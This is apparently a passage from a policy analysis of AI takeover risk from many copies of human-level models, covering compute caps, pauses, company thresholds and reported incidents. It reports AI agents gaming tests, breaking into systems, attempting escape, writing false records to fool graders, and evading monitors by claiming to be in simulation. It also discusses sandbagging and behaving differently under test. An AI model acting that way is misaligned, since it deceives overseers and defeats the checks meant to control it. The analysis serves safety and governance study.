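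This is good evidence for the third condition, that small failures share causes with larger ones. Cheating on a programming exercise, a minor nuisance in itself, seems to have been an early form of the behaviour that led to break-ins. Anthropic had already been trying to remove such exercises. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring and flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems. But its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, so some flawed environments stayed in use.

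Anthropic also thinks a mistake it made in training Mythos 5 probably contributed to the model's bad behaviour. It had left out of the final training some exercises designed to teach models to accept failure and respect limits, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now thinks the exercises were not particularly to blame for the laziness. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

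The companies also changed how they test and train. Anthropic paused its security evaluations and added a monitor that can block an attempted escape as it happens. Outside testers must now check that the test environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in August. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

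### How far the incidents settle the dispute

Much of this fits Barak's predictions. The failures grew from milder versions, and the damage was limited enough for the companies to investigate and respond. The agents at OpenAI gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters and then got caught, which is close to what Kokotajlo had not expected to see. OpenAI also found that the agents were not perfectly united. Some recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to join in, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

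But the agents were cheating on a test, which has an immediate benefit. The incidents are strong evidence that AIs with bad short-term aims will reveal themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this without giving up their argument. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that could achieve its aims only after a successful takeover. Kokotajlo's condition also concerned an AI scheming against its company, whereas these agents seem mostly to have been trying to get a better score.

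Anthropic's repeat tests also had a version of the problem with Bob. The newer models did serious harm only when they had correctly said that their surroundings were fake, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a situation they believed was real. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI will behave better in a mock situation than with real power, whereas these models may have behaved worse because the situation was mock. In both cases, if an AI can tell tests from real situations, its behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour outside one.

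Failures may also be getting harder to see. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. When researchers hid the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but Cotra reports that about 7 percent of the OpenAI transcripts her team examined contained false records of what the agent had done. The agents meant to fool an automated grader, but false records could also mislead a human investigator. Cotra thinks this might be the last warning so clear, because future groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem. Her intuition is also that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. If that is even roughly right,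 the steps between failures are larger than Barak's argument requires.

Even failures that nobody tries to hide can take a long time to find and fix. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to respond effectively after the first sightings in late May, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Better monitoring should shorten these delays. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the company had improved that system with the incident in mind. A new kind of failure could still take months to recognise. If use of a human-level model doubled every two months, a flaw that took seven months to find would by then be in about eleven times as many copies.

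## Use inside AI companies and the argument that models are too weak

A company can also run many copies of a model internally before releasing it. It is disputed whether a million copies doing one company's research could take over, but if they could, alignment would have to work before the model's release.

### Why a check at release may come too late

Suppose a company uses a human-level model for its own research as soon as it has one, and releases the model to the public d months later. Suppose also that the copies inside the company would need L months to cross the takeover threshold. If L is less than d, a safety test at release comes too late.

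The delay between internal use and public release can be long. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also has an internal model, which it calls Model 2, that it does not plan to release. A test that applies only at release would never apply to Model 2.

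METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made the general case in January 2025, when many company safety policies focused on testing models before public release. That approach suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer. METR thinks powerful AI is more like a dangerous pathogen, which researchers have to secure long before anyone uses it outside the laboratory. Someone could steal the model, or employees could secretly misuse it. AI agents working inside the company could sabotage its research, copy themselves to outside computers or win over human supporters, and they could do some of this during training.

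METR also points out that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can withdraw a model to stop outsiders from misusing it, and end internal use to stop its own staff from doing so. But as long as the company keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), somebody can steal them.

METR recommended that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, avoid building any they could not handle safely, and test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security and monitoring inside companies, published policies for deciding when to scale up, and much stronger protection for whistleblowers. It considered testing before release necessary but not sufficient.

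If human-level AI could take over, a company that tests a model before using it widely in-house would also have to repeat the test as it ran more copies of the model or gave them more permissions.

### Whether delaying release makes things worse

Someone who accepts METR's argument might conclude that companies should wait longer before releasing models. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against this unless companies also slow down development and internal use. A misaligned AI could shape its successor's goals during internal research, and by the time of release the successor may be able to fake good behaviour, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape.

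While release is delayed, outside researchers can't study the newest models, governments and the public are slower to understand what is happening, and a few people have capabilities that nobody else does. According to the post, sharing a model with selected partners gives only some of the benefits of a full release.

The gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the delay. If automated research produced four or five years of progress in one year, as Greenblatt guesses, a four-month delay would leave the public behind by 16 to 20 months of progress at today's pace.

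The post concedes that delaying a model's release probably reduces the risk that people will misuse it in the next few weeks or months, though the effect over one to five years is less clear. Early release also lets rival companies use the model for their own AI research or train their systems on its output, which the post calls plausibly the biggest disadvantage. It also grants that pressure to delay release might do good indirectly, by eventually leading companies to delay internal use too.

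How convincing this is depends on the model's capability. If a model is too weak to take over however many copies are running, releasing it early gives society experience at fairly low risk. But releasing a human-level model could supply the copies and access that a takeover needs, and according to the post itself, an AI would need more capability to take over from inside a company than after a public release. If human-level AI could take over, releasing a misaligned model early might therefore enable the takeover.

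According to a footnote in the post, the best policy for models nearly able to automate AI research would be to release them publicly before using them for that research. This could provide some of both benefits. People would see how a model behaved in less critical work before it helped to build its successor. A company that did this would give up a head start over its competitors, so few are likely to volunteer.

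### The argument from incapability

Under an incapability argument, a model is acceptable if it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument has allowed companies to use their models widely without knowing much about the models' motives. It is attractive because abilities are much easier to test than motives.

The argument works because an attempt is dangerous only if it can succeed:

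risk = chance that the AIs try × chance that they succeed if they try

Suppose a company is willing to accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of AI takeover. If a takeover attempt would succeed 1 time in 10,000, the company stays within its limit even if the AIs are certain to try. If an attempt would succeed 1 percent of the time, the chance that they try must be no more than 10 percent. If it would succeed half the time, that chance must be no more than 0.2 percent. The company needs far better evidence about the AIs' motives in the last case, even if the motives are the same in all three.

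The argument that models are too weak fails at the takeover threshold, where by definition an attempt has a real chance of success. Companies could rely on the argument until shortly before superintelligence arrived if only superintelligence could take over, but they would have to stop earlier if copies of a human-level model could do it. They might have to stop even without having trained a new model. The claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how many copies are running and what they have access to.

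A careful company would have to give up the argument some way below the threshold, because tests show what a model did, not the most it could do. A model might deliberately underperform, or users might later get more out of it than the testers did. The problem seems to be growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a company's estimate of the model's chance of success could be ten times too low, it should stop relying on incapability once the estimate reaches a tenth of what it would accept.

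A company can keep the chance of success low for longer by adding safeguards, such as monitoring the copies or restricting what they can reach. This raises the threshold, but the company can then claim only that the model is too weak to get past those safeguards, rather than too weak to do harm. It also needs evidence that the safeguards work against a model that is trying to defeat them.

### What Anthropic's risk reports have relied on

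Anthropic has published several of these arguments, and METR has reviewed them, so readers can see how they have changed. In the first, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

A February 2026 report relied on incapability more directly. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe through automated research because it could not easily replace even entry-level researchers. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but did not find that the risk was high. Even if Anthropic had chosen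 the 16 employees at random and all of them had agreed, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed. A survey also measures what people think a model can do, and they may not have tried to find its limits.

The other possible support is evidence about motives. In a March 2026 review of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, given that models can often tell when they are being tested. Sensitivity greatly affects how much reassurance a clean result provides. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and an assessment finds nothing. If the assessment catches 80 percent of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If it catches only 30 percent, because most misaligned models recognise the test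 and behave well, the chance falls to about 7 percent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, combines all three kinds of evidence. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring, restricted permissions and other safeguards would probably prevent milder or rarer misalignment from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

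The safeguards are the weakest part of this argument in the worst case, where a model is severely misaligned throughout and nobody knows. Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be avoided in that case, so safety would depend heavily on the model being too weak to cause such harm. Anthropic also relies partly on its experience with earlier models, but acknowledges that capabilities and motives might change suddenly with scale. That experience would be least useful just when models became strong enough for the incapability argument to fail.

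Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

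This lightweight review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't establish how dangerous the models were. But it shows a serious problem with timing. If limited capability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens with each better model, and the methods meant to replace it may not detect that the risk has risen. The review also came out 97 days after the date the report covered, and by then a company could be running many more copies of its models.

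METR also assessed AI companies other than Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is far short of a takeover, but it shows that companies can no longer rule out every kind of deliberate misbehaviour by arguing that their models are too weak.

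### What could replace it

Once a company can no longer argue that its AIs are too weak to take over, it has to show that they would not try or that its safeguards would stop them. Neither is easy to show at present. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. She also shares the worry that training may only teach models to do well on alignment tests.

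Safeguards are easier to test, because people can play the misaligned AI and try to defeat them. The results so far are not very reassuring. METR's *Updates* page lists two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks. In March, a METR employee found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents. In October, one employee from METR and another from Redwood Research found a number of them in OpenAI's. Companies can fix the weaknesses found, so these exercises also improve the safeguards. But a million copies of a human-level model could spend far more time looking for weaknesses than two people could in three weeks.

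Cotra thinks outsiders can't yet do much to verify companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She would like companies and independent investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that competitors could copy methods that work and outside scientists could check the reasoning. The evidence would be especially useful for internal models, which outsiders can't test.

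Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting how much AI research AIs do, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. But commercial secrecy limits what such evaluators can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers largely have to trust METR's judgement.

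### Company thresholds for AI research

Companies also set thresholds in advance and promise to take more precautions when a model reaches them. The thresholds for AI research are the most relevant here, because a model can reach them while it is used only inside the company. The wording of these thresholds changes often. Anthropic issued four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and May 2026, and a fifth, version 3.4, took effect in July. The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, and later revisions may differ.

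| Threshold | Trigger | What it requires | Compared with human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve | Risk reports, but no fixed commitment to stop | Probably below |
| OpenAI, "High" | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security | Below, or near it in one job |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | "Fully automated AI R&D" | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | At or above it in AI research |
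| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use substantially speeds up AI progress from historical rates | Stronger security and a safety review | Probably below |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate" the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security and a safety review | About human level in AI research |

The thresholds based on the pace of research do not measure capability directly. If AI does a share f of the work k times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up by:

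speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

An AI that did 60 percent of the work six times faster would double the pace of research, even if people still had to do the other 40 percent. The AI might be useless at that 40 percent, so it could be well short of human level. A human-level AI, on the other hand, might not double the pace if research depended mainly on scarce computing power.

Assessments of whether Anthropic's models have met its threshold have already conflicted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its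 overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

As Zinner points out, both of Anthropic's statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. It also makes sense to base an early warning on expected progress, since a company that waits for clear proof may get it too late. But if METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic crossed the line almost four months before it said so. A threshold gives useful warning only if people can agree that they have reached it before the danger arrives.

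Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says version 3 of the company's policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company at the frontier can do more to raise the whole industry's standards. That is a reasonable argument against stopping alone if less careful competitors would carry on. But it leaves outsiders with no assurance that Anthropic will slow down once its models' limited capability is no longer a good reason for confidence.

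OpenAI's "Critical" threshold has a much firmer consequence, but it may come too late. It requires either an AI that is superhuman as a research scientist or a rate of progress five times that of 2024, sustained for several months. A company could run many copies of a human-level AI researcher for some time before meeting either condition, and those copies might take over from inside the company. Google DeepMind's automation threshold is closer to the point at which human-level AI might become dangerous, and the company's safety reviews cover large-scale internal use as well as public launches. But none of the thresholds refers to the number of copies running or the access they have outside research, so a company could cross the takeover threshold without triggering any threshold in its own framework.

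### Whether the law covers internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly covers internal use. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions only the law's rules on public release, which require large developers to publish a transparency report that includes their assessments of catastrophic risk.

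SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise in their frameworks. Calvin says Anthropic's framework for complying with such rules contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. So California may learn that a company considers its internal models risky, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must stop using them.

EU law is less clear. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly once a company places a model on the EU market. Under the Act's introductory text, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. By default, the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. This would include any human-level system of the kind Karnofsky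 imagined. A regulator could therefore argue that the Act covers such a model even if the company never sells it, while the company could argue that it never placed the model on the market.

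## Limits on computing power, copies and research

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and many proposed limits on AI apply to training compute, which is a rough guide to capability. If only superintelligence could take over, a limit on capability might be enough, because a model below the limit would be safe however many copies ran. If large numbers of human-level copies could take over, governments would also have to limit how many run and what people let them do.

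### From capability to numbers

A cap on running compute translates directly into a cap on copies:

copies at once = running compute allowed per second ÷ compute per second for one copy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting an AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That allows a million copies if each needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumes, or 100,000 if each needs 10¹⁵, the biological-anchors report's central estimate. The earlier comparison had a million copies doing one company's research, and people disagree about whether that many could take over.

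How the cap applies to copies depends on what counts as one system, which Aguirre defines as a set of connected neural networks and other software. A hundred million copies that worked for different customers and never communicated might count as a hundred million small systems, each far below the cap. If they began to coordinate, they would become one system far above it. Counting them together fits the premise quite well, since copies are most dangerous when they act together, but a regulator would have to prevent the connection in advance or notice it very quickly. Aguirre describes chip features that could help, such as connecting only to chips on an approved list, or stopping after a set amount of computation until a regulator renews the chip's licence.

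A fixed cap also allows more copies as models need less computation to run. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed to run a human-level copy fell equally fast, a cap that allowed a million copies at first would allow 6.25 million after two years and about 98 million after five. To hold the number at a million, the regulator would have to cut the cap by 60 percent every year.

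The philosopher Toby Ord described a trend that could have the opposite effect in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers had begun to get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem, as well as by training it more. If the first human-level systems need a great deal of compute on every task to reach that level, few copies can run at first, and Ord expects them to have less impact when they arrive. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute as Karnofsky assumed, Aguirre's cap would allow only 10,000 copies.

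Ord also argues that this trend undermines limits on training compute, because a model trained below the limit might become much more capable when it has longer to think. A cap on the compute used to run models would then restrict their capability as well as the number of copies. But he adds that companies can use the extra inference internally to produce training material for the next model. A company might pay for slow, expensive answers once and then train a model to give similar answers cheaply, in which case the shortage of copies might not last long.

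None of these caps controls access, but rules about use could partly make up for that. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on deploying AI above a certain level of capability, so that a government could control how quickly AI replaces workers. The proposal is about unemployment, but slower deployment would also lengthen the scale-up lag.

### Which proposals would bind in time

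Aguirre's caps are meant to stop superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has the same purpose but sets much lower limits. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Under the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China would agree to slow down, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the plan alongside an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

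| Proposal | Limit on new models | Limit on running copies | Would it bind before human-level AI at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | 10²⁷ FLOP in total | 10²⁰ FLOP per second for one system | Possibly, if human-level AI takes a lot of compute to train or run |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²²; restrictions on research | No set number for existing models; larger groups of chips only in monitored sites | Yes, if countries adopt it before human-level AI exists |
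| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced development | None for permitted models | Probably, depending on the traits and the pause |
| Plan A | A pause at AI that beats top experts | Countries trade compute permits and limit growth to one doubling a year | No |

Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4 and a thousandth of what Karnofsky assumed training human-level AI would take. If Karnofsky's figure is right, the cap would prevent human-level AI. If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough, only the cap on the compute used to run AI would limit the number of copies.

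Aguirre himself doubts that compute caps would prevent dangerous human-level AI unless the caps were quite low. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he relies on licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Courts could also order dangerous work to stop. Liability may make a company more careful, but nobody could collect damages after a successful takeover. Aguirre agrees that liability is not ultimately the right tool for preventing large-scale risks.

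He also accepts that human-level AI might be manageable, since society already mostly manages its many clever people. He mainly worries that AI would not stay at that level. The comparison with people is less reassuring if the AIs are copies of one model, because they may all share the same flaw and companies can add millions of them in a year.

The draft treaty would restrict training much earlier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AIs can automate AI research. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

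The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Aguirre's figures imply that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 16 could run about 160 of Karnofsky's copies. The rule would make it much harder for an escaped AI to build a hidden population of copies on rented computers, the danger in Karnofsky's scenario of a careful world.

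But the treaty would let people keep using existing models. If it took effect after a company had trained a human-level model, that model might count as existing, and the training limit would not stop the company from running more copies. Scher and colleagues say human-level AI poses significant risks, but their main concern is superintelligence. Someone who thinks human-level AI could take over would want the treaty to say which existing models people may run, and how many copies.

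The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also ban systems below superintelligence if they have certain "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that this includes AI that people already use. If so, the Act would restrict AI well before human-level AI runs at scale, but people would lose AI they already use. The Act would still not limit how many copies a company could run of a model with none of the listed traits, so a hundred million copies would be legal. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That would probably delay superintelligence, but it would not stop companies from deploying a human-level model throughout the economy.

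Plan A differs most sharply from the policy that the premise would support. Its pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI already beats top experts at almost everything and its population is doubling once or twice a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo thinks pausing at this level helps limit the danger of losing control. Yet the AIs would have the numbers and access needed for a takeover by human-level copies, and more than the needed ability. Kokotajlo imagines that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might solve alignment in a few years. By the earlier formula, they would do the work of about 420 billion people, or more than 80 times the world's working-age population.

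Plan A includes protections against this. Companies would publish how they train their models, so outsiders could check which values they were trying to instil, and many companies in several countries would have equally capable AIs. Alignment research would proceed in stages, starting long before the pause. But if a large population of expert-level AIs could take over, they would have to show restraint by the mid-2030s. The pause until 2040 would give people more time to make superintelligence trustworthy, but no more time to ensure that the expert-level AIs show restraint.

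### The chips that pile up during a pause

A pause that stops companies from training new models but not from buying chips leaves them with far more computing power when it ends. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would be about six times as large (2.5²) after a two-year pause.

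The 2.5-fold figure measures new sales, not all the chips in use. If sales keep growing steadily and old chips stay in service, the total eventually grows at about the same rate. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) comes closer to measuring the number of copies, because it estimates how much agent work all the chips sold so far could do. That capacity grew faster than sales, largely because newer chips are better at running agents. Two more years at the same pace would multiply it by 21, though Epoch expects growth to slow. Six is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of how many times more copies could run after a two-year pause, and it doesn't include gains from better software.

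Chips built during a pause can cancel its benefit. Suppose a takeover needs a hundred million human-level copies, and the only obstacle is a shortage of chips. Without a pause, human-level AI arrives in January 2028, when the world's chips could run 16 million copies. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it reaches a hundred million copies by January 2030. A two-year pause on new models delays human-level AI until January 2030, when there are already enough chips for a hundred million copies, so a takeover becomes possible in the same month as it would have without the pause.

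More generally, let H be the date when human-level AI would arrive without a pause, P the length of the pause, and T the date when the world has enough chips for a takeover. Then:

earliest takeover by human-level copies = the later of H + P and T

In this example, a three-year pause would delay the danger by only one year. If the number of chips also stayed constant, a two-year pause would delay the danger by the full two years, until January 2032.

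This example is deliberately harsh. Even with plenty of chips, companies would need time to give the copies access to anything important. They might also buy fewer chips if they expected no new models. The pause would still delay superintelligence, and researchers could use the time to study weaker models. However, they would lose the two years in which they could have studied human-level systems while there were too few copies to take over.

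In his 2023 post *We're not ready*, Karnofsky warned that a campaign for a full pause might produce only a partial one. Governments might ban large training runs for a while but leave companies free to improve algorithms, refine existing models, and expand their hardware.

Kokotajlo worries about the same thing in Plan A. If the agreement collapsed and countries started racing again, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they signed it. At 2.5-fold growth a year, capacity reaches 10 times its starting level after two and a half years and 100 times after five. He proposes that if the agreement breaks down, countries destroy the data centres built since it was signed, so that everyone returns roughly to where they started.

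It is hard to see who would force countries to destroy their most valuable machines just when they had stopped trusting one another. Chips that needed regular permission to keep running might be easier to disable, particularly if several countries had to give that permission. Aguirre mentions a version where a certain number of regulators must approve each licence. Limiting the number of chips during the pause would avoid the problem, but it would restrict the economic growth that Plan A is meant to allow.

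### When to slow down

The timing of a pause on new models matters more if human-level AI could take over, because the pause can delay that danger only if it begins before human-level AI arrives. In the earlier eight-year example, human-level AI arrives in 2035, its copies can take over from 2038, and superintelligence follows in 2043. A two-year pause on new models in 2036 would move superintelligence to 2045, but copies of the existing model could still take over from 2038. The dangerous window would grow from five years to seven, and with a hazard of 2 percent a year, the risk over that window would rise from 9.5 percent to about 13 percent.

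The pause might still be worthwhile if it made superintelligence much safer. But to reduce the earlier danger, it would also have to limit the number of copies or their access.

Carlsmith has suggested that if people can tolerate only a limited amount of restraint, they might do best to save it for the period when AIs can greatly speed up safety work but cannot yet take over. A year's pause at that point would allow a year of safety research by AIs as well as humans. Some opponents of early pauses similarly argue that a pause confines alignment researchers to weak models, from which they can learn little about the dangerous ones.

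Carlsmith has several doubts about his own suggestion. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments would gain practice, build institutions and learn to work together. People also have good reason to distrust a plan to develop AI as fast as possible and stop only at the last moment. By then, companies and governments would have a lot of momentum, and AIs could be close to having a real chance of taking over. If large numbers of copies could take over, companies would have to limit the number of copies as well as their capability to keep AIs short of that point.

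In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues for "building the brakes" before anyone knows how much restraint is necessary. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would already be using considerable restraint, and he accuses some opponents of having no plan for a world in which human survival depends on it. But he also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments get ahead. A system that supports safety research and approves new models when they are safe enough is harder to organise than a complete stop, because the countries involved might have to share secret algorithms.

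According to Constantin, Christiano says AI companies should stop improving pre-training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until they can protect the results from theft. He expects setting up that protection to take months, perhaps six to 12. He says "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms.

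Patel explains that if security were bad enough for China to steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, American companies would be unable to slow down even when they saw their own models going wrong. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano argues that six months of fully automated research could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He wrote that in September, when he put the risk of irreversibly losing control within the next year at 4 percent, well below the estimate he gave Patel in November.

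Christiano is mainly concerned with superintelligence, but the case for his proposal is stronger if human-level AI could take over. A better algorithm can let existing chips run more copies by reducing the compute each one needs, and it is much easier to steal than a data centre. If the algorithm spreads, hardware limits restrict the number of copies less than intended. Carlsmith similarly points out that algorithmic progress makes any compute that escapes regulation more powerful, and that governments will find research much harder to monitor than chips.

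Even if companies stopped work on algorithms, they could still run more copies of the models they already have. This matters little while those models are well below human level. If one is already close to that level, or gets close with better tools, companies would also need to limit how much they run it. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

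In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on reducing risks can keep up, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the period substantially.

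In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates how much time such measures would gain. In the AI Futures Project's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, which would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. A six-week delay to one pre-training run, with other research continuing, would gain only two or three days. All these estimates are very uncertain.

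A waiting period restricts what a company may do with a model, rather than how many copies it may run. The company could still sell the new model to the public, much as *Beware delaying public deployment* suggested for models that can nearly automate AI research. But if the model were already human-level and misaligned, it would spread through the economy during the waiting period. The premise therefore supports a second waiting period before a company sharply increases the number of copies or gives them control of important infrastructure.

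Lifland wants companies to pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Lifland then wants governments to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or the draft treaty. Patel's debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo raised the worry that after a pause now, people "still won't understand what's at stake" (Patel). If they see nothing worse than today's incidents, they may decide that the danger was exaggerated, and governments might then refuse a second pause when they needed it more.

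This worry is reasonable, but waiting for people to understand is also risky, because misaligned copies that were waiting for a real chance to take over might give little warning while their numbers grew. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop AI too much. She also doubts that a pause would last forever by accident, because people will not forget a technology with so much promise. Her argument is strongest if the pause would stop dangerous AI. A badly designed pause could use up political support and leave a large stock of chips behind.

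Governments may also be less able to restrain AI later, even if they want to. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, examines changes that could cause this. A growing stock of chips and cheaper inference would both make it harder to limit the number of AI copies.

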